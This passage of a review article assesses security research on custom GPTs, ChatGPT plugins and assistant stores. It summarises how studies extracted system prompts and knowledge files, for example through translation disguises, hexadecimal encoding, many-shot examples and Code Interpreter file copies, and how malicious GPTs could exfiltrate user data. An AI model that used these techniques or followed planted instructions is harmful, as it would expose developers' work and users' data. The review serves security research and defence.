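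To address both problems, Tao and colleagues recommend that platforms show users the full query and the full address. Among users, this would help only those who read them, but it would also make it easier for researchers to see what an assistant is doing.

### Data that stays inside the session

Of the study's tests, the private information test comes closest to the theft of a Social Security number. The researchers gave a grammar-checking GPT a helper file that contained the words "Got you!". They instructed it to write the user's text into that file and show only the corrected grammar in its reply. After a test conversation, the file contained the user's text, "This is a test."

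This is good evidence that a GPT would follow an instruction to copy data without telling the user. But the copy stayed on the virtual machine of the user's own conversation. To steal it, the GPT would also have had to send the file out, for instance through an action. Tao and colleagues conclude that a malicious GPT can "easily steal user data", contrary to ChatGPT's notice that GPTs can't view the user's chats. That conclusion is reasonable given what actions can do, but this test doesn't establish it.

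The opposite attack, in which a user damages a GPT for other users, has the same gap. In the study's scenario, an honest GPT calculates tax with a small Python program. A malicious user edits the program so that it subtracts 10,000 from every result, and later users file incorrect returns. The researchers instead ran a simpler test. They had the GPT create a new file, then looked for it from a second account and didn't find it. The preprint's screenshot of this test still has "TODO" in its heading. In a separate test, a user changed a helper file, but only within that user's own session. The most likely explanation is that each conversation gets its own copy of the developer's files, so an attacker's changes don't reach other users.

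Tao and colleagues deserve credit for reporting these negative results. They add that an attacker could still achieve tainting and permission changes by other means, such as escaping from the virtual machine to the host computer. But they did not try this escape. It would require a flaw in Python or Linux that the defenders didn't know about, and Tao and colleagues don't identify one. An attacker who had such a flaw could do far worse things than edit a tax program, so tainting and permission changes add little to the danger of the escape itself.

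The study also lists the separation between sessions as a repudiation weakness, because the changing machine identifiers might make an attacker harder to trace. But giving each session a separate machine is a standard way to protect users from each other, and is probably why the tainting attack failed.

It also makes the fork bomb less alarming. A fork bomb is a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the computer runs out of resources. The study says that it crashes the GPT, but includes no screenshot. If each session has its own machine, the attacker would mainly crash their own conversation. Other users would be affected only if the machines shared resources without firm limits, which is why the study recommends limiting the number of processes.

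The traffic-flooding attack would be hard to scale up. A malicious developer would make a GPT visit a chosen website during every conversation, so that its users unknowingly flood the site. If the GPT had 1,000 conversations a day and made ten extra visits in each, the site would receive 10,000 requests a day, or about one every nine seconds, which an ordinary website can handle. The attack would need an extremely popular GPT or far more visits per conversation, and OpenAI could notice either.

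### A theft with the server included

In *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (January 2024), Antebi, Azulay and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel described a GPT they had built called "Psychology", which invited people to talk about their problems. When a user asked for a private conversation, the GPT appeared to agree. It then used an action to send the user's message to an outside server, where the researchers stored it in a database.

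This is still level 2, because the researchers built the assistant and also played the patient. But the demonstration covers every step from the user's message to the attacker's database. It also includes an obstacle that was absent from the Purdue tests, a permission request that ChatGPT displayed before sending the data. Antebi and colleagues expected that users, trusting OpenAI, would approve the request without opening it to see what it contained. That is plausible, but they did not test it on users, so the success rate against real people is unknown.

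Their other GPTs attacked programmers. The taxonomy has three classes of threat: steering users towards insecure software, giving them malicious code, and stealing information. To demonstrate the first two, they built five coding assistants:

- A Java assistant advised users to install an old version with a known flaw, Log4Shell, and then added code to exploit it.
- Two assistants, for PHP and C, wrote code that worked but was open to common attacks.
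- A Python assistant slipped in lines that would delete the contents of the Windows folder.
- A file converter replaced a well-known library with one whose name differed by a single letter.

The last trick works only if someone has published a harmful library under the misspelled name. Antebi and colleagues describe what such a library could do, but show only that the GPT would insert the name. When a user asked the researchers' "General IT Expert" GPT for help logging in to Discord, a chat service, it replied with a link labelled as login support. As printed in their paper, the link leads to Discord's own domain. The test illustrates how a GPT could present a phishing link, but does not show that anyone could capture a password with it.

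OpenAI's platform flagged and removed some of these attacks, and others did not produce the desired result, but the team got past many of the defences. The paper supports the claim that a determined developer could build harmful GPTs in early 2024, but it gives little indication of how many attempts that would take because it doesn't include a success rate for each attack.

The researchers also tested whether ChatGPT could detect the attacks. It recognised every attack except information theft from transcripts of the conversations, and all of them when given the GPTs' instructions, files and actions. The difference makes sense, because malicious code is visible in a transcript, whereas a conversation with the "Psychology" GPT looks like one with a sympathetic listener. Store reviewers would therefore do better to inspect a GPT's configuration than to chat with it. However, the test was small,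 and the researchers do not report how often ChatGPT flagged harmless GPTs. A real attacker could also write less obvious instructions, or keep the harmful part on the outside server, where reviewers would not see it.

### Published plugins that could do harm

A few months earlier, in *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) had examined plugins that other people had published, rather than building malicious products themselves. They asked what a dishonest person could do with each one.

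The researchers downloaded the public descriptions of 268 plugins from OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023. Each plugin had one description for people, another for the model, and a specification of the data it could request. The researchers compared each plugin with a list of possible attacks, and if one seemed capable of an attack, they usually installed it and tried the relevant function. They revised the list as they went, adding attacks they came across and changing those that turned out to be infeasible.

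The result is a taxonomy of 16 attacker goals, with a count of plugins that had a relevant capability for 12 of them. These are the largest counts, together with two goals that would be especially serious:

| Attacker's goal | Plugins with a relevant capability |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 |
| Harvest user data | 35 |
| Hijack a user's account | 27 |
| Capture all questions on a topic | 14 |
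| Capture questions meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over the user's machine | 2 |

These are not counts of attacks, and Iqbal and colleagues mounted none themselves. They stress that the capabilities they found may come from bugs, poor privacy practices or the design of the platform. The two plugins in the last row helped users manage remote servers. One asked users to authorise its key on their server, and the other asked for their password or private key. A dishonest developer could then have logged in and taken control, but an honest one would also have needed some form of access to provide the service.

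PDF Exporter, which turned ChatGPT conversations into PDF files, similarly received the text of the conversation, which in the researchers' test included login credentials. The plugin's privacy policy said that it did not collect, store or share personal information, but its specification included nothing to prevent such information from being sent. Reflect Notes, a note-taking plugin, promised end-to-end encryption, yet the researchers saw it receive a conversation unencrypted. These are level 3 findings about careless or misleading handling of data, and neither shows that the developer misused anything.

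Other findings concern competition between plugins more than crime. Expedia's plugin told ChatGPT to use it for all travel questions. When two rival travel plugins were also installed, ChatGPT sent the researchers' questions to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred. ChatGPT also sent questions to Jio, a shopping plugin, even when the user had asked for Tira, an installed competitor. The store also listed two copies of Upskillr, with identical code but different developers. The second copy's server did not respond, so the researchers could not tell whether that copy was an impostor or a mistake.

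AMZPRO, a ChatGPT plugin for Amazon sellers, affected conversations even when it wasn't used. Its description told ChatGPT always to reply in English. The researchers installed it and asked a question in Urdu without using the plugin, and ChatGPT answered in English. The instruction was harmless, but the test showed that a third party's text could change the model's behaviour for a whole session. An instruction to collect passwords would work by the same mechanism, although the model might be more inclined to refuse it. ChatGPT's 2026 plugins also work without the user calling them by name, so the problem could return, but a test from July 2023 is poor evidence of how current models would respond.

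In one case the fault lay with the model. The researchers installed two shopping plugins and asked ChatGPT for shoes, and it attributed the same products to both plugins. One plugin, Tira, was from a beauty shop that very likely sold no shoes, and the links to its site did not work, so ChatGPT had probably invented the Tira results. Someone who saw only the chat might have accused the plugin's developer of fraud.

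The researchers considered submitting a malicious plugin to test OpenAI's review. They decided against it because they might have accidentally harmed users, and because a single person was already known to review all the published plugins. When they sent their findings to OpenAI, the company replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that users and plugins were also at risk. At least one developer told them that it had reported its plugin's problem to OpenAI, which could have fixed the problem but did not.

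### The attacker missing from the list

Tao and colleagues and Antebi and colleagues showed what a malicious developer could do, but they used assistants that no criminal had published. Iqbal and colleagues studied products that real people used, but as far as anyone could tell, most of the developers had done nothing malicious. Neither approach can measure how often attacks happen, because that would require access to real conversations or to the servers that receive the data.

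The threat model in the custom GPT study has a large omission. It excludes the case in which the developer and the user are both honest, so none of its 15 vectors is indirect prompt injection by an outsider. The closest is website spoofing by a malicious user, but that aims to lead people to a bad website, whereas an injection gives instructions to the assistant.

Earlier in 2023, Iqbal and colleagues had already listed malicious instructions in the data a plugin returns as a threat, and noted that a plugin might point the model to a web page containing them. They also assumed that an outside attacker could take over any of the parties, which makes their list broader, though they built no attacks to go with it.

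STRIDE may be part of the explanation, since none of its six categories is specific to text that a model mistakes for a command. Shostack's *PHANTOM-B Whitepaper*, a guide from a threat-modelling consultancy, offers a companion checklist because STRIDE may not cover threats unique to language models. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) starts with the parts of the assistant instead of the types of harm. It maps possible attack paths from four modules: the developer's prompt, the chat history, the tools and the knowledge files.

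Tao and colleagues note the underlying weakness in their recommendations, which is that custom GPTs do not separate instructions from data. They suggest copying the Harvard architecture, a computer design that stores programs and data in different memories. Separate storage would keep a user from overwriting a developer's files. It would do less against planted instructions, because the model would still read them together with the developer's instructions.

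## Attack tests on published assistants: instructions and files

Tao and colleagues took instructions and files from a few strangers' GPTs, which showed that a user could do it but not how often it would work. Other researchers have since tried it on hundreds or thousands of published assistants. In these tests, the developer is usually honest and the researcher plays a dishonest user. A success is level 3 evidence because the assistants belong to other people.

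### Getting an assistant to repeat its instructions

The model receives a custom GPT's instructions as ordinary text, which it can repeat, translate or summarise as easily as a pasted email. OpenAI made copying easier by putting the same sentence before every developer's instructions. An attacker who knows that sentence can tell the assistant where to start copying, and can check that the reply starts in the right place.

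If the assistant refuses to reveal its instructions, the attacker can disguise the request as another task, such as spell-checking or translating the earlier text. A model that has learned to refuse direct requests may still translate the text, which reveals the same information.

In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested 216 custom GPTs within weeks of the feature's launch. OpenAI had made 16, and the other 200 came from outside developers listed in an online directory. Because the same request can produce different replies, the researchers allowed up to three attempts and counted a success if any produced the information they wanted. They obtained instructions from 210 GPTs (97.2%). Some of those instructions included an order not to share them. Among the GPTs that resisted, one replied only "Error", and another asked for a valid description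 of a social media post, apparently because its developer had told it to respond to nothing else.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) covers 14,904 GPTs, those still available from a random 5% of a dataset of 349,000. A program sent fixed messages, one for each of seven attacks, and the researchers scored each GPT as vulnerable or not. They report that 92.90% revealed their instructions, although their abstract gives 92.20%.

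The researchers seem to have attacked far fewer than 14,904 GPTs. They analysed only 200 from the store's "Other" category and 200 without a category. Adding up their results for all nine groups gives 4,318 leaks among about 4,648 GPTs, or 92.90%. The sample is still large, but not random. The two groups cut to 200 seem to have held about 10,700 of the 14,904 GPTs. The leak rate varied little between groups, from 88.54% for image generation to 95.31% for programming, so a fuller test might have given a similar result.

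Ogundoyin and colleagues also conclude that more than 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection, but they don't say how many attacks a GPT must resist to count as adequately protected. The figure is mostly about misuse of assistants, because six of the seven attacks try to make the GPT produce forbidden material, such as a fake email from a bank, a program that records keystrokes, or instructions for explosives disguised as a bedtime story. The fake email could harm the bank's customers, but it takes nothing from the GPT's developer.

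The researchers sent the same seven messages to eight of OpenAI's own models, and none revealed its instructions. They take their results as a sign that customising a model makes it more vulnerable. The comparison is weak for this attack, because ordinary ChatGPT has no developer's instructions to reveal and the request referred to the standard opening of a custom GPT.

In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei, Xue and their co-authors (2025) tested 10,000 GPTs from three bands of popularity between July and October 2024, using attacks that were harder to refuse at each stage. Simple requests worked on 9,515. Disguised requests worked on another 161, and the researchers got instructions from 217 more by adapting their wording to each GPT's replies. They asked each of the remaining 107 what it did and how, then asked it to help a student write instructions for a similar assistant.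 In 54 cases the result worked much like the original. This is closer to reverse engineering than to extraction, since the attacker gets a substitute for the instructions and may never see the original wording.

*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (December 2025) later tested the top-ranked GPTs in each category of the store. By then, these ran on newer models, GPT-4o or GPT-5. The published percentages imply a sample of 96. A basic request extracted the instructions of 77 GPTs (80.2%). The researchers tried 12 harder variants on the other 19. Some well-known tricks, such as telling the model to play a character without rules, failed every time. Writing the request in hexadecimal code worked on 12 GPTs, and putting a long series of invented examples of compliance before the request worked on 16. Together, the attacks extracted the instructions of at least 93 of the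 96 GPTs.

The basic request was less successful here than Yu and colleagues' requests were two years earlier. The models may have improved, but popular GPTs may also have more careful developers, and the two samples differ too much to distinguish between these explanations.

### What defensive wording achieves

Many developers try to prevent extraction by telling the assistant to keep its instructions private. Wei and Xue found such warnings in 2,157 of their 10,000 GPTs, but simple requests still extracted the instructions from 77.5% of these. Longer warnings worked better, especially if they included examples of suspicious requests and a set reply to them. But some GPTs revealed their instructions even when sent a request from their own list of examples. Wei and Xue suggest this happens because the model picks its words partly at random, and they recommend filtering requests with ordinary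 software before they reach the model.

Persistence also helps the attacker. Yu and colleagues gave four experienced attackers from their own team ten attempts each against GPTs the team had built with a popular defensive text. All four extracted the instructions when Code Interpreter was on. When it was off, only one succeeded, on the ninth attempt. Yu and colleagues write in the main text that the attackers got past the defences in all cases, but their results table includes the three failures.

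The December 2025 researchers report a much better defence. They rebuilt some of the GPTs with added protective wording and found that none of their attack methods could still extract the instructions. However, they wrote the wording to counter those attacks, and it names several of them. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they did not test their defence against an attacker who could study it and adapt. They rightly describe the wording as a proof of concept.

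### How knowledge files get out

Knowledge files can be more valuable than instructions, since they may contain a book, a course or a company's internal documents. Yu and colleagues tried to obtain files from 24 GPTs and succeeded with all of them. They first found the files' names and sizes through an OpenAI interface that returned more information than the website displayed, then asked each assistant for a file by name. GPTs with Code Interpreter supplied a download link. The others printed the text in the chat, sometimes only in part. In one published example, the assistant offered the first 50 lines. OpenAI restricted the interface after the researchers reported the problem.

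Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, looked beyond the conversation, at everything ChatGPT's servers sent to a user's browser. They found five routes by which information about knowledge files leaked:

- *Store records.* When someone searched the GPT Store, the browser received the number and types of each GPT's files, and an identifier for each file, although the page did not need them. Of 651,022 GPTs, 154,870 had knowledge files.
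- *The start of a conversation.* ChatGPT sent the browser a hidden message that listed the files' titles, types and sizes.
- *Retrieval.* When an assistant searched its files, the browser received the full text of some of them. This affected 55.3% of the files in the GPTs tested.
- *Code execution.* Users could download the original files through Code Interpreter.
- *Conversation.* Users could ask the assistant about its files and hope that it answered correctly.

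The first three routes required no prompt injection. A user only had to start a conversation, for which a blank message was enough, and inspect the data their browser received. Telling the assistant to refuse questions could not close these routes, because the assistant did not control what the server sent. Shen and colleagues blame a design in which the server sent everything and relied on the web page to hide what the user should not see.

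Only a GPT's smallest files leaked, up to a total limit of about 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Shen and colleagues therefore suggest that developers first upload several files of random characters, to use up the limit before retrieval reaches the real files.

Code Interpreter created the most serious leak because the programs it ran could read the folder of knowledge files, as Tao and colleagues had shown. An access control let only the developer download the original files, and other users who clicked on a link to one got an error message. But the control did not cover files that a program created during the conversation, so if the assistant copied a knowledge file, any user could download the copy.

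Shen and colleagues tried to download the original knowledge files from 450 randomly chosen GPTs. They succeeded with 284 of the 296 GPTs that had Code Interpreter enabled (95.95%) and with none of the 154 that did not. Among the GPTs with Code Interpreter, six of the 12 failures came from technical errors that would have affected any download, and the other six came from defensive instructions. The researchers estimate that about 80,000 GPTs were vulnerable to this attack.

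The access control may also explain an earlier failure. Shen and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues had little success downloading original files from GPTs and attributed this to unknown problems in ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues had more success, but they asked for converted copies, which would have avoided the control if it already existed in November 2023.

Two of the researchers reviewed 566 of the downloaded PDFs. They judged that 163 infringed copyright, 365 were probably legitimate, and 38 were unclear. The infringing files included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, and training materials for certification exams that cost more than $2,000. In those cases, the leak often spread material that the GPT's developer had no right to upload. Other files were more sensitive for their owners, such as internal documents from a listed company worth about $400 million.

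Switching off Code Interpreter stopped the downloads but also removed a useful tool. The effect of defensive wording was unpredictable. Shen and colleagues took three defensive texts from GPTs that had resisted and added each to three test GPTs with different instructions. One text failed on all three, although it had worked in a GPT with no other instructions. The most effective text was short and explicitly banned downloading and copying, but one GPT using it still leaked one of its four files.

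OpenAI acknowledged Shen and colleagues' report, but custom GPTs with Code Interpreter still let users download knowledge files, so developers who turn it on should treat those files as public. The researchers could also open a window on Poe, which hosts assistants from many developers, that displayed their own test assistant's files. They found no leak on FlowGPT, a similar service.

### Telling real text from invented text

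A researcher who extracts instructions from someone else's assistant usually has no original to compare them with. Language models can invent convincing instructions, often with help from the assistant's name and public description. If a GPT called "Tax Form Helper" replies that its instructions are to check forms and be polite, it may have copied this or made it up. Even a reply that begins with the standard opening sentence may not be genuine, because a model could reproduce that sentence and invent the rest.

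The studies dealt with this in different ways:

| Study | Sample for the main test | What counted as success | Check for invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 216 GPTs, up to three attempts | Getting the instructions or file | None described |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | About 4,648 GPTs, one fixed message per attack | A score of 1 for the reply | None described |
| Wei and Xue | 10,000 GPTs, up to ten attempts per stage | A reply containing the standard opening sentence, in the first two stages | Repeated extraction and rebuilt copies |
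| Shen and colleagues | 450 GPTs with knowledge files | Downloading an original file | File names in ChatGPT's network data |
| *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* | 96 top-ranked GPTs | A reply containing the instructions | The same attacks on copies with known contents |

Leaked files are easier to verify than leaked instructions, because a model won't invent a complete, formatted textbook when a user asks for a download. File names are easier to invent, but Shen and colleagues checked the names that assistants gave in conversation against the real titles in ChatGPT's hidden messages. The answers had an accuracy of 0.842 with Code Interpreter on and 0.654 with it off. Some assistants left files out, and others listed files that didn't exist.

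Code Interpreter probably helped because a program can read the file names from the folder, while an assistant without it can only use the text the platform gives it. The result casts doubt on studies that count any list of file names as a leak. It doesn't cast doubt on the downloads, because the researchers had the actual files.

Shen and colleagues decided not to study the leakage of instructions because they had no equivalent record to check against. Wei and Xue acknowledge that they had none either, and used two substitutes. For the first, they chose 500 of the GPTs that had revealed their instructions in response to simple requests, and extracted each GPT's instructions three times using differently worded requests. For about 80% of these GPTs, the versions were more than 90% similar. Many of the others differed because one version also included OpenAI's own instructions for its built-in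 tools. A model is unlikely to fabricate the same long text three times, so this is good evidence that detailed instructions were extracted accurately. The evidence is weaker for short, generic instructions, which a model might fabricate the same way each time.

For the second check, Wei and Xue built copies of 50 GPTs from the extracted instructions and asked the copies and the originals the same questions. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the answers of copy and original scored 0.814 on average, close to the 0.825 for two answers from the same original. But the copies also had the originals' names and descriptions. Wei and Xue didn't test copies that had only those, so it isn't clear how much the extracted instructions contributed.

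In the December 2025 study, the researchers attacked GPTs they had rebuilt themselves and compared the output with the instructions, tools and files they had put in. They report that the attacks extracted this information accurately, but they give no error rate. This check supports the method, but it can't confirm that the text extracted from any particular GPT built by someone else is accurate.

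Their defence could also fool the other tests. It tells the assistant to answer suspicious requests with dummy instructions that have a standard-looking opening. An automatic test that only looks for such an opening could record a successful attack even though the defence had worked. Few GPTs are likely to have used this trick in 2024, but it could distort future surveys if developers adopt it.

Together, these checks make it very likely that most published GPTs would reveal their real instructions to a determined user, but they don't justify figures as precise as 92.90%.

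### Making assistants misuse their tools

The December 2025 study also tested whether GPTs would use their built-in tools in ways the researchers considered against OpenAI's rules. They asked the image generator for a realistic picture of a policeman shooting at a fleeing thief, Code Interpreter for a list of the top-level folders on its virtual machine, and web search for a summary of an erotic story. They tried each request three times and counted it as a success if at least one try worked.

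The basic requests worked in 40.5% of cases when the researchers typed them directly into the chat. The researchers then put the same requests in a program that the ChatGPT desktop app could read, and told the GPT to follow what it found there. This worked in 92.2% of cases. When they put the requests in an uploaded document, the rate was 95.4%.

The researchers call these last two methods indirect prompt injection and knowledge poisoning, but in both, the same person planted the text, opened the conversation and told the GPT to obey. In a real indirect attack, the user would have asked for something else, such as a summary, and the planted text would have had to change the assistant's task. The tests show that models checked requests in files less strictly than requests in the chat, but not that an outsider could have taken over someone else's conversation.

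The other two methods' advantage over direct requests is also smaller than it seems. The best disguised request, written in hexadecimal, succeeded in 75.8% of cases, but the researchers tried it only where the basic request had failed. Including the cases where the basic request worked brings the total to about 86%, compared with 92% and 95% for the other two methods. The results were not very harmful either. They included a list of system folders, which contains no personal data, and a picture of a police shooting that could appear in an ordinary comic.

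The same study reports that GPTs disclosed the details of all 40 custom tools (actions) and all 24 knowledge files that the researchers tried to extract. Knowing an action's operations and the data it expects makes the GPT easier to copy, but doesn't by itself give an attacker access to the service the action connects to or to other users' accounts.

### Retests on the models of 2026

Testing with a known secret avoids mistaking invented text for a leak. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the instructions of 363 models and told the models never to reveal it. They counted a leak only if a reply contained the exact code, which no model could have guessed.

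The attacker was an AI agent that a researcher steered part of the time. It got the code from 296 models. Fifty did not reveal it, and another 17 could not be tested, for instance because they produced only sound. For 116 models, the first attack that worked was a single message asking for a French translation of their instructions. Working alone for about five and a half hours, the agent got the code from another 59. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that powered the agent, also leaked the code.

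GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which ran custom GPTs in earlier years, all revealed the code. Many of the newest models kept it secret, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and every version of GPT-6 tested. More than 2,700 further conversations, most of them with models that had resisted so far, produced only one more leak. Newer models were not always more resistant, however, as GPT-5 kept the code secret but the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed it.

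Serpa and colleagues point out that a model that resisted their attacks may still be vulnerable to others. They also tested models on their own, without the tools, files and long instructions of a published assistant. This probably makes the newest models look safer than assistants built on them. A short code is easy to recognise as a secret when the model is explicitly ordered to protect it, but most developers of custom GPTs gave no such order. An assistant also has to act on its instructions, so a patient user can learn much of their content from its behaviour, whereas a code does not affect behaviour and cannot be inferred this way.

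GPT-5 kept the code secret, but most of the top-ranked GPTs in the December 2025 study, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5, revealed their instructions. The difference between the two kinds of secret may help explain these results. The 2026 results are good evidence that models have become better at keeping a secret when told to, but only indirect evidence about the plugins that are replacing custom GPTs.

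### Leaked collections and copied assistants

People who aren't researchers also extract assistants' instructions. Serpa and colleagues describe public GitHub collections of the instructions for Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, including details of how they use tools. Companies with professional engineers make these products, so the problem isn't limited to GPTs built by amateurs. The collections had more than 137,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, which suggests wide interest.

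The collections are at least level 4 evidence, because strangers attacked real products without a research purpose. They reach level 5 if a company's instructions count as lost data. Their accuracy is harder to judge, since a collector can also mistake invented text for the original. Confirmation from the company would settle this, and researchers have sometimes obtained it. In a 2023 project called HouYi, which Serpa and colleagues summarise, a team attacked 36 commercial AI applications and found 31 vulnerable, in some cases to theft of their instructions. Ten vendors confirmed the flaws.

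An obvious reason to steal instructions is to publish a copy. To look for copies, Wei and Xue compared the instructions they had extracted from GPTs by different developers. They found 12 pairs with identical or nearly identical instructions. Ten of the pairs were no longer available in the store, and the other two were pairs of writing assistants.

The sample of 10,000 GPTs contained only twelve matching pairs, but it covered a small part of the store, so the originals of most copies would have been outside it. The matches also don't prove theft, because two developers may have used the same template from a website, or one person may have had two accounts. Proving theft would require knowing which GPT came first and how the second developer got the text. The evidence that extraction works is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has led to copying.

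### Whether instructions are secret at all

Some security experts would not call the leakage of instructions a flaw in itself. OWASP, which publishes widely used security guidance, advises developers not to treat instructions as secret or rely on them for security. Serpa and colleagues report that OWASP also warns against storing passwords, database logins or API keys in them. If a shop's assistant must never offer a discount above 10%, the checkout software should enforce the limit, so that a customer who reads the rule or talks the assistant out of it still can't get a larger discount.

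This is good advice for credentials and rules. If a developer follows it, leaked instructions don't give anyone access to an account. It is also easy to follow in a custom GPT with actions, because the developer can enter an API key in a separate login setting. If someone pastes a key into the instructions instead, whoever extracts it may be able to run up charges on the owner's account or read the owner's data. The GPT studies count leaked instructions rather than working keys, so they don't show how often this happens.

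But the advice doesn't help developers whose product is the wording itself. A developer can move a key out of the instructions, but the model needs the wording to follow them. Yu and colleagues argue that instructions can take considerable creative work, and that someone who has both the instructions and the files can publish a copy and claim it as their own. Files can be partly protected. Ogundoyin and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive data on an outside server, which could send the assistant only the passages it needs for each answer. A user could still collect those passages one question at a time, but this would be slower than downloading the whole file.

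There is a stronger case for calling file downloads a flaw than for calling revealed instructions one, because OpenAI had built a control to stop users from downloading the original files and the copying trick bypassed it. Whether revealing instructions is a flaw depends largely on what the developer wanted. Only about a fifth of the GPTs that Wei and Xue tested had any wording to protect their instructions. Some of the other developers may not have known that users could extract the instructions, but others may not have minded, since explaining them to a curious user does not necessarily harm anyone.

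## Surveys of assistant stores: what published assistants collect and do

Researchers who survey assistant stores mostly look for misconduct by developers, who were usually the victims in the extraction tests. The researchers download the listings of thousands of published assistants and examine what data the assistants request, what they offer and where they link.

These surveys report three kinds of problem that people often conflate: an assistant may collect more data than it needs, it may break the platform's rules, or its developer may intend to harm its users. A weather assistant that asks for an email address collects too much data, and an assistant that disguises AI-written essays as a student's own work breaks OpenAI's rules, but neither attacks its users.

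### From a data field to a theft

Suppose a tax helper's action has a field for the user's taxpayer number. Four things would have to be true before anyone could say that the developer misuses these numbers:

1. The action's specification declares the field. Anyone who downloads the specification can check this.
2. The assistant fills in the field and ChatGPT sends it. A researcher can check this by entering an invented number and recording the request.
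3. The developer keeps the number after answering the question. Normally only the developer's server would show this.
4. The developer uses or sells the number in a way the user did not agree to. The evidence would have to come from a victim or an investigation.

Most surveys of data collection stop at the declared field, and a few observe data being sent.

*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) examined 119,274 GPTs, collected in May 2024, mainly from unofficial directories. The researchers found 4,592 actions, in 4.6% of the GPTs. Developers use ordinary language to describe the data an action requests, so the researchers had GPT-4o sort 40,261 descriptions into 145 data types, such as email address or city. Three reviewers checked 2,013 randomly chosen descriptions and found that the model had picked the right type for about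 92%.

Half of the actions requested at least five items of data, and a fifth requested ten or more. The most common type of data was the search query, which actions collected in 46.5% of the GPTs that had actions. Search tools need a query to work, so this figure doesn't show that actions collected more than they needed. To judge that, the researchers had to consider what each assistant was for. Healthy Chef, a recipe GPT, had two actions. When the researchers used it, they saw ChatGPT send their ingredients and dietary preferences to a recipe service, and their whole request, including health information, to an advertising service. Producing the recipe did not require sending that data to the advertising service.

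Wu and colleagues also report that 9.1% of GPTs with actions collected passwords, API keys or other security credentials, which OpenAI prohibits. That is about 0.4% of the whole sample. Most of these cases involved API keys, and only 0.7% of GPTs with actions requested passwords. An API key field may be meant for the developer's own key to a paid service, in which case the user discloses no credential.

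The clearest case was Cax TaskPal, a task-management GPT that prompted the researchers for a username and password. The stated reason was OAuth, which doesn't normally require handing over a password. This is level 3 evidence that a stranger's GPT collected passwords against the platform's rules. It doesn't show what the developer did with them, and an inexperienced developer might have built a login this way without meaning harm.

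Many developers seem to have been inexperienced. Almost 2% of the GPTs with actions included one called "OpenAI Profile", an example from OpenAI's own page for building GPTs. This action could request a user's phone number and email address. Wu and colleagues suspect that many developers added it by accident, so some assistants may have requested personal data that their developers didn't intend to collect.

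### What privacy policies leave out

Wu and colleagues could open the required privacy policy for 94% of actions, but more than a third of the policies appeared under several actions. Among the policies that recurred at least four times, about a third belonged to an outside service such as GitHub or Google, and 27% were empty. A few links led only to a one-pixel image of the kind websites use to track visitors.

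The researchers then used a language model to compare the data each action requested with its policy. They report that only 5.8% of actions clearly disclosed all the data they requested, although this figure includes vague disclosures such as "data about how you use our website".

The true figure is probably higher than 5.8%, because a single wrong flag by the model is enough to exclude an action. Two people checked the model's work on 625 items of data from 113 actions. Its accuracy was 87.44%, its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was 86.57%, and its recall (the share of real problems it flagged) was 98.77%. These figures imply that about a quarter of the items were properly disclosed and that the model wrongly flagged roughly half of those. The broader finding that policies fail to disclose most of the data is more reliable, because the human reviewers found the same.

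Poor disclosure is weak evidence of bad intent. A developer may link to an empty privacy policy page out of carelessness, and one who intends to steal data can still publish an excellent policy.

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, made a similar comparison and concluded that 1,688 of 5,767 actions (29.27%) collected too much sensitive data. The actions they rank as worst cast doubt on this figure. The first is the US National Park Service's data service, which they say over-collects nine types of data, including videos, passports and purchases. The second is PubMed, a US government database of medical papers. A specification can describe the data a service returns as well as the data it requests, so the videos may be of parks, and the passport may be the booklet in which visitors collect park stamps.

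Recording real requests would avoid this mistake. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) presents a tool that captures the data GPTs exchange with outside services, but even a complete recording would not show what the developer does with that data.

### Toxic words and malicious intent

Hou and colleagues collected 786,036 assistants from six stores: the GPT Store, FlowGPT, Poe, Coze, Cici and Character.AI. They obtained the instructions of 57,317 and classified 15,996 of these (27.91%) as having "malicious intent".

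An assistant received this label if a language model gave its instructions a total score of at least 0.6 for toxic content and its text contained at least two words from a dictionary of 31,783 toxic terms. The terms that appeared most often include "intimate", "love", "fight" and "power", so a romance or a fantasy battle could meet both conditions.

FlowGPT accounted for 13,562 of the 15,996 assistants flagged for "malicious intent". The store allows adult content if the developer labels it, and figures in the published version of the study imply that about 8,900 of the flagged assistants, more than half of the total, had this label. In the GPT Store, the researchers flagged only 3.19% of the assistants whose instructions they had, or about 730.

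Hou and colleagues checked a random sample of 374 results and found that 92.51% were correct. This suggests that their method finds content in their categories well, but sexual or violent content still isn't evidence of an attack.

Some cases are more worrying. One FlowGPT assistant was described as "the most secure AI source", but its instructions contained code for spreading viruses. Mismatches between description and instructions are often not malicious, however. For example, the instructions of an assistant called "Book Summary" contained only the word "hello".

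The researchers also asked suspicious assistants for harmful material, such as a phishing email that appeared to come from a company's IT department. They found 616 that could effectively help with at least one kind of malicious activity. Hou and colleagues say in the preprint that these assistants have "exploitable vulnerabilities", and in the published version that they have "backdoors". A backdoor is normally a hidden way into a system, whereas these assistants answered ordinary requests. The researchers report no comparison with the same models without a developer's instructions, so it isn't clear how often the assistants helped because of those instructions.

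### GPTs that break OpenAI's rules

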